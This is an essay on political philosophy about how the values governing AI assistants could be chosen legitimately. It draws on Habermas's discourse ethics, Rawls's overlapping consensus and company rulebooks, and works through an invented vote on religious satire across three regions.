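# Consensus and contestation as ways to choose the values an AI system follows

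## One AI system, many populations, and the question of legitimacy

OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of other companies each serve people in many countries with a small number of AI models. Those people disagree about religion, sex, politics and what counts as an insult, so any response to a request for a joke about a prophet or a speech against abortion favors some values over others. Someone chose those values, deliberately or by leaving them to chance, and people who would have chosen differently can reasonably ask why they should accept the result.

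A decision about an AI system's values is legitimate if people who disagree with it still have reason to accept its standing. Legitimacy differs from correctness. A taxpayer may think a tax foolish and still grant that parliament had the right to pass it. Two schools of political theory offer rival accounts of legitimacy. Discourse ethics, developed by the German philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free and equal argument. Agonistic pluralism, best known through the Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe, treats conflict over values as permanent and holds that people should conduct it as adversaries who accept each other's right to oppose. Both theories are older than today's AI assistants and would have to be adapted to a product that a private company sells across borders.

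### Where values enter a system

Much of a chat model's manner comes from preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people several answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the model towards answers of that sort. Nobody has to write down a principle. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that the constraints are implicit in many individual judgements. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adds that the method as companies now use it aims at average preferences and so smooths over legitimate differences between groups. He blames the incentives of deployment more than the mathematics. Developers could preserve the disagreement in the data, but the need for a consistent, scalable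 product favours a single coherent way of responding.

Other values are set out explicitly in a rulebook, a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic calls its rulebook a constitution and uses it in training. According to Fortune (2026), the model critiques and revises its own responses in light of the constitution's principles. The 2023 version drew on both the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, which suggests that Anthropic had wide latitude in choosing sources. In the current version, Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral between philosophical positions. Where it cannot be neutral, it aims for judgements that wide swaths of stakeholders can be reasonably comfortable with.

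OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their level of authority. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can vary system rules. Instructions from developers (here, the companies that build products on the model) come next, followed by instructions from users and then guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI revises the text often, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update on 18 August 2026.

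A rulebook consists mostly of defaults, the behaviour a model shows when nobody has asked for anything else. People who never think to change a default are left with it. Claude, Anthropic's model, gives balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but Anthropic lets a business switch that off, for example to produce one-sided material for debate practice. Users can switch on profanity or brutal criticism of their work.

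An AI system can also be adapted to different regions. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows local curricula, and sets a limit for all localized versions: they may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. Where the law requires an omission, the model is to tell the user what type of information is missing and why. This limit may face a harder test in the Gulf. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, which relays reporting by Semafor, OpenAI is working with an Abu Dhabi company on a custom ChatGPT that may include content restrictions. The claim that the state wants the chatbot to project a political line consistent with the monarchy's comes from a single unnamed source.

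### The technical question and the normative question

Steingrüber and Baum divide the problem of aligning an AI system into a technical question, how to make the system reliably follow a given set of constraints, and a normative one, what those constraints should be. Progress on one may not bring progress on the other. OpenAI tests its models against its own rulebook and reports compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A score of 100% would show that OpenAI can get the behaviour it wants, but not why people in Jakarta or Dallas should want the same behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make between values.

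Critics often confuse how values are instilled in an AI system with who chooses them. *Democratizing value alignment from authoritarian to democratic AI* labels both RLHF and constitutional training "authoritarian". Steingrüber and Baum reply to this kind of charge that these are techniques for instilling values, equally open to values from any source. A panel of philosophers or an assembly of citizens could write the constitution or provide the preference data.

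In practice, an engineer who picks the raters, words the question and averages the answers has settled much of the normative question, even though the work looks technical. Kasirzadeh (2024), who warned of "pluralistic washings" in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, found this even in projects that set out to include many perspectives. Their developers had to decide what to count as a value, which population to ask, how to measure the answers and how to resolve conflicts between them, and they relied on unstated assumptions about what is legitimate.

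*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes two other problems from the normative one. The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. The dynamic problem is keeping up as the target changes. A perfect opinion survey would show what people want, but its results would eventually go out of date.

At present the companies answer the normative question themselves. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from across the company approves them. OpenAI reports with some surprise that "real consensus is often possible" once contributors write the trade-offs down precisely, but these contributors all work for the same company. For an earlier version, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and it acknowledged that the studies did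 not yet reflect broad perspectives.

### The justificatory gap

Steingrüber and Baum use disagreement to explain why it matters who chooses an AI system's values, even if the values are good. Reasonable people differ over which considerations bear on a decision and how much weight each deserves, and so do the main ethical theories. They argue that the rational response is to be unsure what is right. They also describe a deeper "metanormative" uncertainty about whether there is a correct answer at all, whether one answer holds for everyone, and whether anyone has a reliable way to find it. Law and social convention are sources of norms too. Taking food from a supermarket's bin may be morally fine but illegal, while talking much too loudly in public breaks only a social rule. A model has to weigh all these norms together to reach a verdict, and people also disagree about how to weigh them.

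A developer that was certain its rule was correct could justify the rule to anyone who objected by showing them that it was correct. Without that certainty, the developer can't give this justification, and this leaves a "justificatory gap". Democratic approaches are meant to fill the gap with a political justification instead of a theoretical one, namely that the people the rule affects had a say in making it.

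The gap does not by itself prove that the filling has to be democratic, as Steingrüber and Baum are careful to say. They call the alternative epistocratic, meaning that experts or ethical theories supply the values, and experts have a tool made for uncertainty. The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". Give each ethical theory *i* a credence *p*ᵢ, let *CW*ᵢ(*a*) stand for how choiceworthy option *a* is if that theory is true, and choose the option with the largest sum

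*EC*(*a*) = Σ *p*ᵢ · *CW*ᵢ(*a*).

A developer could apply this without consulting anyone. It would probably not satisfy a dissenter, who would likely dispute the credences as well, but democrats have to argue that point rather than assume it.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects aggregated human preferences as a target altogether. It proposes fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for plural values beyond them. These standards leave much of what people fight about unresolved. Religious satire, for example, can be honest, and whether it is lawful depends on the country.

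### When a refusal coerces

The gap matters most where someone exercises power over someone else, and Steingrüber and Baum consider two kinds of power. Someone with justified authority, such as a teacher, can issue commands that give others real reasons to act. Someone with coercive power, such as a police officer, can restrict what others are free to do. Steingrüber and Baum take coercion to be the more pressing worry because AI models rarely command anyone. For example, a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed restricts its passenger without issuing a command. The coercer, if there is one, is the person or organisation that set the constraints, and the model is the means. Coercion can be real even when it is indirect, as when an abusive partner controls someone's bank account.

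A refusal coerces a user when it blocks something she wants to do, on grounds she does not endorse, and she has no reasonably easy way round it. In their main example, an assistant will not buy meat for its user because its constraints forbid it. If she can easily switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, she is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. But the refusal becomes coercive if that assistant is the standard way to shop, by law or in fact, and is very hard to do without.

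OpenAI relies on similar reasoning when it gives developers wide latitude to restrict their products, trusting that those who restrict too much "will be less competitive in an open market". In the same document, however, OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology comparable to basic internet infrastructure, which is very hard to stop using. OpenAI sensibly concludes that it should impose few root rules. But it also relies on users being able to leave, which will become harder as its forecast comes true, and having several assistants to choose from doesn't help users if they all refuse the same things.

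Steingrüber and Baum argue that getting from here to a case for democracy requires showing that a model's constraints can coerce, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that experts could not prevent it. They find problems with every step. The second requires confidence that coercion is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with general uncertainty about what is wrong. The fourth has a plain counterexample, because nobody is coerced if the market offers enough differently aligned assistants, whoever wrote the rules. For at least some uses, they favour hybrids in which experts and the public both contribute and institutions guard against monopoly and excessive uniformity.

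### A pooled vote on satire

The following case and its numbers are invented. One assistant serves three regions, and its developer must decide whether it should write satire of sacred figures. The developer asks everyone and pools the votes.

| Region | Population | Share for permitting | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 million | 80% | 240 million | 60 million |
| B | 500 million | 52% | 260 million | 240 million |
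| C | 200 million | 10% | 20 million | 180 million |
| All | 1,000 million | 52% | 520 million | 480 million |

Suppose permission wins with 52% in a flawless count, with one vote per person and no fraud. The rule still applies in region C, where nine in ten people object to it.

Voters in region C could not have stopped it. Even if all 20 million supporters there had changed their minds, the vote would have tied at 500 million each. Region C lost because someone decided before the voting began to pool it with A and B (whether a single region should decide for itself is a question about levels of decision). The counting rule also affected the result. If each region had equal weight, averaging the three percentages would put support at about 47%, and the assistant would decline. Arithmetic cannot settle whether to give equal weight to people or to regions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable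 nor Sufficient* cites Baum and Slavkovik's argument that aggregating preferences can merely relocate the normative choices.

The ballot also had only two options. The developer could have offered a third, such as declining by default and writing the satire on explicit request. *Justice After Identity* (2026) and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) both invoke the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions at once. His theorem doesn't apply to a two-way vote, but this vote was two-way only because somebody limited the options. Someone may also have shaped the opinions being counted. Seth Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) that people could manipulate a society's values to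 bias the systems that follow them. Here, a campaign that shifted opinion in B by slightly more than four points would reverse the rule for all three regions.

A defender of the vote might answer that large majorities tend to be right. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss, supports this idea: if a question has a correct answer, and each voter independently has a better than even chance of finding it, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the electorate grows. With a billion voters, even a 52% majority would be overwhelming evidence. But the regional figures rule out the simple version, in which all voters have the same independent chance of being right. If that were so, the three regions' shares would lie within about a hundredth of a percentage point of one another, and they are 80%, 52% and 10%. One can rescue the theorem by supposing that people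 in C are worse judges of the matter, but that premise would be hard to justify to them.

None of this makes the opposite rule legitimate. If the assistant declined everywhere, 480 million opponents would overrule 520 million supporters, and a satirist in A with no other tool could complain of coercion in the sense above. A believer in C could not make that complaint if the assistant permitted satire, because a stranger's satire does not stop her from doing anything. She objects to what the assistant produces for others, and a test based on users' freedom does not account for that objection. A and C disagree partly about how much it should count.

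### What a procedure owes the people who lose

The pooled vote is a case of aggregation, which combines separate judgements into one result by a rule such as averaging or voting, without requiring anyone to agree or argue. The losers are entitled to equal weight in the count and an honest total, but not to a reason for the result or to anything more once it is out. Losing a national election is easier to bear partly because another one is coming, but a single vote on satire is final unless someone arranges another. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes the related argument that genuine conflict between values deserves to stay visible in deliberation, drawing on the philosophers Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and John Rawls. An assistant that routinely writes the satire gives no sign that 480 million people voted against it.

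Contestation means that people affected by a rule can challenge it publicly and have some power to get it changed. Region C may still lose today, but the developer owes it a place to object, an answer, and a real chance of a different rule later. LaCroix argues for institutions that let affected communities contest or reshape decisions about a system's objectives and evaluation. A feedback form alone does not qualify. OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes to the Model Spec, but its staff decide which suggestions to adopt. Contestation also has a downside for the winners, because satirists in A could never treat their permission as final.

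Consensus, or agreement by all the parties concerned, promises the most. It requires that each person be given reasons she accepts, and strictly speaking it produces no losers, because no rule is adopted without everyone's agreement. But *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) observes that some decisions, including a model's constitution, require convergence and cannot preserve every disagreement indefinitely. While the three regions argue, the assistant either writes the satire or declines, and any one person who prefers what it already does can prevent a change by withholding agreement. The parties would therefore first have to agree on the starting point and the rules of the discussion. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem: a democratic procedure rests on norms, such as free and equal participation, that some of the people it is meant to bind may reasonably reject.

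## Discourse ethics and agreement without coercion

Discourse ethics offers an answer to the bootstrapping problem. Apel and Habermas claimed that nobody can argue without relying on a norm of free and equal participation, so anyone who argues against that norm already relies on it. If they were right, the three regions in the satire case would not have to agree on ground rules first, because they would accept the rules by arguing with each other. Most critics dispute the further inference from what people take for granted when they argue to what they owe each other when they act.

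Habermas, who died in 2026, developed discourse ethics as a correction of Immanuel Kant. Kant's test of a moral rule is whether a person could will it as a law for everybody, which one person can decide alone. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that Kant tacitly assumed each of us could imagine being in everyone else's situation. That may work among people who live in much the same way and want much the same things. Among people who differ more, someone applying the test alone tends to universalise her own outlook. An engineer who asks herself whether she would mind a joke about her own church learns only how easily she herself takes offence. Habermas therefore replaces the private test with a discussion in which participants examine the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world, and must also take up everyone else's perspective.

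### The principles D and U

Under Habermas's discourse principle, or (D), a norm can claim validity only if everyone it concerns could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse, which is an argument about what people should do. Habermas uses "discourse" narrowly, so haggling and advertising don't count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, people switch to discourse when the understandings they normally act on have broken down, and they take part by giving reasons meant to convince everybody.

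Under the universalisation principle, or (U), a norm is valid if all concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects that its general observance would have on each person's interests and values. Each participant has to accept the norm's effects on others as well as on herself. For example, a satirist must also be able to accept the burden his freedom places on a believer, and she must be able to accept the burden her protection places on him.

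(D) sets a condition that any justified norm would meet, but it doesn't specify how to show that a norm meets it. For moral norms, (U) supplies a rule of argument for showing this, which is to examine the consequences for every person and see whether all could accept them together. Habermas came to regard (D) as more general because legislators can also apply it to law, whereas (U) applies only to moral norms.

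Habermas changed the wording of (U) over the years. The 1983 version was a necessary condition, and it also required people to prefer the norm's consequences to those of the known alternatives. By 1996 he had dropped this comparison and included people's value-orientations as well as their interests. In the amended translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the condition had also become sufficient ("if and only if"). Without the comparison, (U) gives no way to choose between two incompatible rules on satire if everyone could tolerate either one.

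In discourse ethics, accepting a rule means being persuaded by the reasons for it. Habermas contrasts this kind of agreement with a contract, which each party signs for its own advantage. If region C dropped its objection to satire in return for cheaper subscriptions, the regions would have a deal, but the rule would be no more valid than before.

### What people take for granted when they argue

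Habermas singles out four presuppositions of argument:

1. Inclusion: the participants exclude nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
2. Equal voice: everyone has the same opportunity to contribute.
3. Sincerity: participants mean what they say.
4. Absence of coercion: only the force of the better reasons moves people to say yes or no.

In an earlier list, borrowed from the legal theorist Robert Alexy, Habermas explains what equal voice involves. Anyone may question or introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.

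Real arguments fall short of all four conditions, but Habermas's claim is about what people have to suppose while they argue. If a developer announced that a panel of believers had approved its satire rule, and a journalist then discovered that the developer had paid the panel to approve it, the public would stop treating the approval as a sign that believers can accept the rule. On Habermas's account, people react this way because they had been relying on sincerity and the absence of pressure.

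Apel used this point against the moral sceptic. Someone who denies a presupposition of argument while arguing commits what he and Habermas call a performative contradiction, in which the act of asserting something relies on what the assertion denies. G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it" is the usual example, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. Someone who gives listeners reasons to conclude that their judgement of reasons is worthless has a similar problem, because the argument relies on that judgement.

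Apel thought that a minimal ethics follows directly from the presuppositions of communication, and that this gives it an ultimate justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas held that the test identifies these presuppositions without justifying them, and that no substantive moral norm follows from them directly. The philosopher Christoph Lumer found that Habermas had attempted Apel's stronger argument in a manuscript and later abandoned it. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* also describes a growing controversy between them over how far the theory must accommodate real-world constraints when it is applied.

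Habermas had reason to be cautious, because only people who argue can commit a performative contradiction. A censor who bans a joke without giving a reason does not commit one.

### From the rules of argument to U

Habermas only sketched the derivation of (U), and he changed its order. In 1983 he started with (U) and inferred (D) from it, and in the 1990s he went the other way. The later version amounts to something like this:

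1. People who no longer share a morality, and who refuse to settle their conflicts by force or by bargaining, have only the practice of argument left to build on.
2. Anyone who argues presupposes inclusion, equal voice, sincerity and the absence of coercion.
3. To justify a norm is to show that all concerned could accept it in such an argument. This is (D).
4. Under those conditions, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can decide the outcome.
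5. Therefore a norm is justified when all could jointly accept its consequences for each, which is (U).

In the first premise, Habermas imagines people whose moral consensus has collapsed but who still believe that their conflicts have right answers. They look for a shared idea of the good life, fail to find one, and notice that they are at least still deliberating. An opponent may say that many people would rather defer to scripture or a ruler than argue about their convictions. Habermas replies that people argue in every culture, if only informally, and that no other practice could replace argument. That is plausible for argument in general, but it is much less obvious that elders who argue among themselves about what scripture requires presuppose that unbelievers and foreigners have a right to join in.

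The political theorist Amy Allen makes a version of this point. She argues that Habermas's principles rest on a theory of modernisation that treats European modernity as the more developed stage of a learning process. Habermas anticipates the suspicion of Eurocentrism and proposes to dispel it by deriving (U) from knowledge of what arguing involves, without appeal to any particular culture. In the same text, however, he concedes that this derivation needs support from modernisation theory to make (U) plausible, so his reply relies on the theory Allen criticises.

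One objection to the second premise is that rules for a conversation may not bind people who have left it. Habermas largely agrees, and uses the point to answer a different objection, that the derivation is circular because it assumes the equality it is meant to establish. He replies that the presuppositions are not moral rules. Inclusion means that access to the discussion is open, and the absence of coercion concerns the exchange of arguments, "not … interpersonal relations outside of this practice". This reply avoids the circularity but weakens the premise. A company that debates its satire rule with region C must let C's speakers talk and must not threaten them, but these requirements don't yet settle what the company's assistant may write. Obligations outside the debate come only from norms that have passed (U), so the whole argument depends on the steps that are supposed to produce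 (U).

A norm that passes the test of discourse may still not change what anyone does. As Habermas puts it, there is "no direct route from discursively achieved consensus to action". A person who knows what is right has no good reason to act otherwise, but may still act on other motives. In his later work, Habermas looked to law for part of the remedy because it can back a norm with sanctions.

Someone who believes that a norm holds because God commands it will reject the third premise, since she thinks validity has nothing to do with agreement. Habermas answers that moral rightness is like truth, except that agreement among well-informed people helps to make a norm valid, whereas their agreement about a fact is only a sign of how things are. His reason is that there is no objective moral order that they could be getting wrong, which is the point the believer disputes. John Rawls, Joshua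 Cohen and Charles Larmore made a related complaint that Habermas's political theory depends on controversial philosophical doctrines about meaning and method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly replies that a theory of legitimacy can have disputed philosophical premises without doing the damage that a constitution with disputed religious premises would do. A developer could likewise seek everyone's agreement to a rulebook without asking anyone to accept a theory of language.

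The derivation fails at the fourth premise. Suppose everyone in three devout regions follows the same scripture. They debate satire with all four presuppositions in force, and they all agree to forbid it because scripture does. Nobody lies, makes threats or excludes anyone. Their norm meets the condition in (D), but nobody mentions anyone's interests, so they reach it without the comparison of consequences that (U) requires. The rules of argument determine who may speak and how, but leave open what kind of reason will persuade the participants.

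According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of Habermas's critics and almost none of his followers think that the logical derivation of his universalisation principle (U) works. James Gordon Finlayson argues in *Modernity and morality in Habermas's discourse ethics* that such a derivation is impossible. Habermas himself retreated and called (U) a proposal he had reached by abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Finlayson thinks this is the best way to read it, and that the inference then rests on extra premises from modernisation theory.

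William Rehg, the possible exception among the followers, supplies the missing premise by saying more about what a moral norm is. A moral norm obliges everybody, so its acceptance affects each person's pursuit of her interests and her idea of a good life, and people justifying such a norm to one another will have to discuss those effects. With this premise, (U) looks much closer to a consequence of (D). But people in the devout regions could reply that they do not think of moral norms that way.

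Seyla Benhabib drew a more radical conclusion. She considers (U) redundant and would keep (D), supported by two openly moral premises that she calls universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. Roughly, everyone capable of speech and action has a right to take part in the moral conversation, and all have the same rights within it. Her version is easier to defend because it does not claim to derive morality from the rules of argument. But it brings back part of the bootstrapping problem, because a dissenter can reject egalitarian reciprocity without contradicting himself. A narrower form of Apel's argument survives and is still useful. Anyone who claims that a rule is justified, and offers reasons to the people it affects, cannot consistently refuse to hear theirs.

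### Knowing what everyone could accept

Both principles require only that everyone affected by a norm could agree to it. Nobody has ever assembled all the people a norm affects, and some of them are not yet born. Habermas therefore allows "advocatory" discourse, in which the people present imagine and argue the case of those who are absent. In the extreme case, two people might speak for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that with this much idealisation the difference from Kant's solitary test "has all but disappeared".

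The objection is fair against the claim that dialogue differs in kind from solitary reflection, but it is weaker against the claim that dialogue is more reliable. Two engineers are hardly better placed than one to speak for a billion people, but a few hundred people from region C would probably raise objections that neither engineer had thought of and correct the engineers' account of the ones they had. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for a group to endorse, is one attempt to find agreement among actual participants.

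The philosopher Christopher McMahon found a further ambiguity in what it means to accept a norm jointly. In the weak sense, each person decides independently that the norm suits everyone, and the decisions happen to coincide. In the strong sense, the group makes a single judgement. McMahon reads Habermas as wanting the strong sense and thinks it is incoherent. If each participant waits for the others before judging, none of them has a reason to judge from her own point of view. Worse, anyone who breaks a norm thereby withdraws her agreement, so the norm is no longer valid and nobody can accuse her of breaking it.

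The best available reply is to treat every verdict as fallible. Habermas holds that anyone who claims a statement is true must defend it against all future objections, and he treats the rightness of norms as analogous to truth. On this view, an actual agreement is evidence that a norm would pass, and the evidence is stronger when more of the affected people took part and were freer to say no. This also answers McMahon's second worry, since a later change of mind need not retroactively abolish the norm. But such evidence never becomes proof, so a developer that announced "everyone could accept this" would be making a prediction.

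### Moral, ethical and pragmatic questions

Habermas distinguishes three kinds of practical question and holds that only moral ones call for everyone's agreement. A pragmatic question is about how someone should get what she wants. An ethical question, in his special sense of the word, is about what is good for a particular person or community, given who they are and want to be. A monastery deciding how to pray faces an ethical question, so it needs only its monks to agree. A moral question is about justice, or what is equally in the interest of all.

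The distinction between moral norms and ethical values keeps (U) from demanding that billions of people share a way of life. It also ranks valid moral norms above ethical values, so a community's traditions count only within the limits of justice. Charles Taylor and Martin Seel reject this order and give the good priority over the right. Others, including Benhabib and Hilary Putnam, doubt that Habermas can separate the two at all, and Matthias Kettner says that he established the distinction by "terminological fiat". Habermas admitted to a "remnant of the good at the core of the right" but thought the distinction still held. Rainer Forst is one of the few who defend it.

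Thomas McCarthy, one of Habermas's main interpreters in English, raised an objection that applies directly to religious satire. (U) requires people to weigh a norm's effects on everyone's interests, but people describe their interests in the language of their culture, which already contains values. When the assistant mocks a prophet, a believer in region C says that it has desecrated something holy, while a satirist in region A says that it has hurt some feelings. They can't weigh the harm until they agree on what it was, and to agree on that, they would need to share some of the values that Habermas had set aside as merely ethical.

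Habermas accepts that needs depend on interpretation. In his explanation of (U), he writes that taking another's perspective requires more than empathy. Participants must be willing to revise how they describe themselves and others, and even the language they use to do so. The satirist may learn that "hurt feelings" leaves out what the believer has lost, and the believer may come to see that for some people satire is a defence against clergy who control their lives. This is an attractive picture of what argument can do, but it asks a lot of the believer. She must go beyond listening to an unbeliever and treat the meaning of "holy" as open to revision, which some believers would regard as a breach of faith. The demand is formally the same for both sides, but it is harder for her to meet.

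Habermas's other reply was to change the question. In *Justification and Application*, he allows that a dispute such as the one over abortion may be so bound up with people's ethical self-understanding that no answer is equally good for all. The participants can then stop trying to agree on what abortion is and ask the more abstract question of how people with incompatible ethical views can live together with equal rights. This often helps, but it does not always remove the problem McCarthy identified, because people may also disagree about what equal treatment is. For example, a satirist might say that equal rights mean everyone may mock anything, while a believer might say they mean nobody has to see what she loves most ridiculed.

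### When agreement fails

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), his main work on law and democracy, Habermas tries to extend the discourse principle to societies too large and divided for unanimity. His principle of democracy states that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a law-making process that is itself legally constituted. This standard is looser than (U), though it sounds as strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, lawmakers may rely on ethical and pragmatic reasons as well as moral ones, and on fair compromises, "so that consensus is a messy and imperfect affair".

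Parliament is half of the process, and the other half is an informal public sphere of associations, media and everyday argument, where people discover problems and form opinions without having to decide anything. In a working democracy these opinions reach parliament, which turns some of them into law. William Scheuerman objects that Habermas gives no detail about where in the institutions public opinion turns into official power. A developer that solicits public feedback likewise needs to specify where that feedback turns into decisions about the AI's values.

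Habermas thinks bargaining is appropriate when the parties' interests conflict and none of them can show that its own is in everyone's interest. Unlike people who reach a consensus, parties to a compromise can accept it for different reasons, and each should do better with it than with no arrangement at all. They may use threats and promises, which discourse rules out. The fairness of the compromise depends on the procedure, which must give the parties equal chances to take part and to influence one another, so that the result does not simply reproduce the bargaining power they started with. The parties must also be able to justify the procedure itself by argument, without bargaining over it, so Habermas's demand for agreement applies to the rules rather than the result.

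Habermas treats majority rule in a similar way. Discussion has to stop at some point because people need a decision, and a majority vote records where the argument stood when it stopped. The minority consents to be bound for now, on the condition that it can still win the majority over with better arguments and reverse the decision. He also holds that citizens must grant one another basic rights, including equal liberties and equal opportunities to take part in making law, and that a majority may not vote these away.

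Habermas's account of majority rule gives the losers far more than a bare count of votes does. The political scientist William Riker and his followers would say that it still promises too much, because the "equal interests of all" that the law is supposed to serve do not exist. Mouffe rejects rational consensus even as an ideal. Habermas's account assumes only that argument sometimes changes votes, not that it will eventually bring everyone together. But if region C's users, about 20% of the world's total, will lose on satire every time, whatever they say, the promise that they may try again is worth little to them.

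### The satire case under D and U

The rule affects far more people than will ever ask for satire. (D) and (U) include the believer in C whom Steingrüber and Baum's test for coercion left out, since the rule affects her values. They also include the minorities in regions A and C, whom regional averages conceal, and people outside all three regions whom the jokes will reach. If criticising religion is dangerous in C, the 10% who favour permission may be an undercount, and their neighbours' silence is not evidence of acceptance.

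Religious reasons count under the later wording of (U), because it mentions people's values as well as their interests. If a believer says that her faith forbids mockery of the prophet, the others have to take seriously how a permissive rule would affect her. But the prohibition alone can't settle the matter for people who don't share her faith, so she needs a reason they could also accept, such as that nobody should have to depend on a tool that ridicules what they worship. The satirist also needs such a reason. "We have always done it here" is an ethical reason that carries weight only in A, but everyone might accept that "people need to be able to mock those who claim authority over them." The developer's legal costs are a pragmatic matter, and its revenue is one party's interest among many.

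Riots are harder to classify. If satire would foreseeably lead to violence, the injuries are side effects that (U) requires people to consider. But if the people threatening the violence are the same people who oppose the satire, counting the injuries lets a threat decide the argument, which the fourth presupposition forbids. Habermas's principles do not determine which description applies.

We cannot tell from the pooled vote whether any rule passes (U), because the votes record what people thought before anyone had argued with them, and (U) concerns what they could accept afterwards. The judgements in this table are therefore guesses about what people could accept after an argument that has not taken place.

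| Possible rule | Who still has a serious objection | Would it pass (U)? |
|---|---|---|
| Write the satire on request everywhere | Believers who depend on the same assistant | Probably not |
| Decline everywhere | Satirists, and dissenters who live under religious authority | Probably not |
| Let each region decide | The minority in each region, above all dissenters in C | Doubtful |
| Never produce it unasked | Almost nobody | Probably |
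| Never help anyone send it to a believer to torment her | Almost nobody | Probably |
| Treat the sacred figures of all religions alike | Believers who hold that only their own are sacred | Perhaps, as a rule for living together |

The rules that seem likely to pass are narrow and don't settle whether an assistant should write the satire. It could follow the fourth, fifth and sixth rules and either write it or decline, so the regions would have to compromise or vote on that question. There is still some progress, because a ban that protected only the majority religion would be ruled out, and so would a permission to mock only the minority's.

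Neither negotiation nor a vote would be easy to conduct fairly. A fair procedure is supposed to neutralise inequalities of strength, but in a negotiation over the rule, region B has more than twice as many potential customers to offer as region C, and only the developer can change the model. Habermas wrote about voting by citizens who have a legal right to take part in making their laws, and users of an assistant have no such right over its rulebook. The three regions also aren't a people in the sense he thought democracy needs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that self-determination requires some civic solidarity, rooted in a shared history and way of life. For its 52% to count as a majority decision in his sense, the developer would have to give region C, by contract, the protections that a constitution gives a defeated minority, starting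 with a date on which region C can reopen the question.

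## Agreement on less than a shared morality

Habermas's test requires so much agreement that it left the main question about satire open. Four other accounts also rely on agreement but need people to agree on less.

| Account | What people agree on | Who has to agree | Why they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping consensus (John Rawls) | Political principles | All reasonable citizens | Each has moral or religious reasons of her own |
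| Modus vivendi | The terms of a truce | Parties strong enough to disturb the peace | Each does better than it would in open conflict |
| Incompletely theorized agreement (Cass Sunstein) | A ruling in a particular case | Whoever has to decide the case | Their reasons may differ or stay unspoken |
| Meta-consensus (John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer) | Which values, beliefs and options are legitimate | The participants in a discussion | They have come to understand each other's positions |

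### The same principles for different reasons

Rawls started from the premise that people who are free to think for themselves will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, however carefully they reason. He called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Gabriel (2020) applies it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, arguing that even a developer that had found the true morality could probably not convince everyone by evidence and argument, so building it into a model would mean imposing it on those who remained unconvinced.

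In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls therefore sought agreement only on political principles, such as freedom of worship, and let people support them for their own reasons. A Catholic may think that God does not value forced faith, a utilitarian that toleration makes people happier, and an atheist that governments should stay out of theology. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Because each person supports the principle on moral grounds, the Catholic would go on supporting it even if Catholics became the majority.

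Rawls counted only reasonable views towards the consensus, and he gave "reasonable" a special meaning. Reasonable people offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if the others do. They also accept that careful and sincere people reach different conclusions about ultimate questions, so they don't use political power to enforce their own conclusions. A believer can be certain that hers is the one true religion and still be reasonable, provided she does not want the state to impose it.

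Nine in ten people in region C oppose the satire, but their reasons may differ. One believer wants an assistant that mocks nobody's sacred figures, even in religions she thinks false. Her neighbour wants protection for his own prophet but enjoys jokes about everyone else's. Rawls's test admits her view and excludes his, while a ballot counts both equally. She and a reasonable satirist from region A would probably agree on freedom of conscience and equal treatment of religions, but still disagree about the joke. Rawls expected such disagreements; he wanted consensus on constitutional essentials and basic justice, and was content to leave most other questions to a vote.

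It is unclear whether an assistant's rules need consensus. Gabriel argued in 2022 that Rawls's norms of justice apply to AI where it shapes the basic institutions of society, and that such systems then need a public justification. This clearly covers a model that decides welfare claims, but probably not one that writes jokes, unless people have come to depend on it so heavily that its refusal works like a ban.

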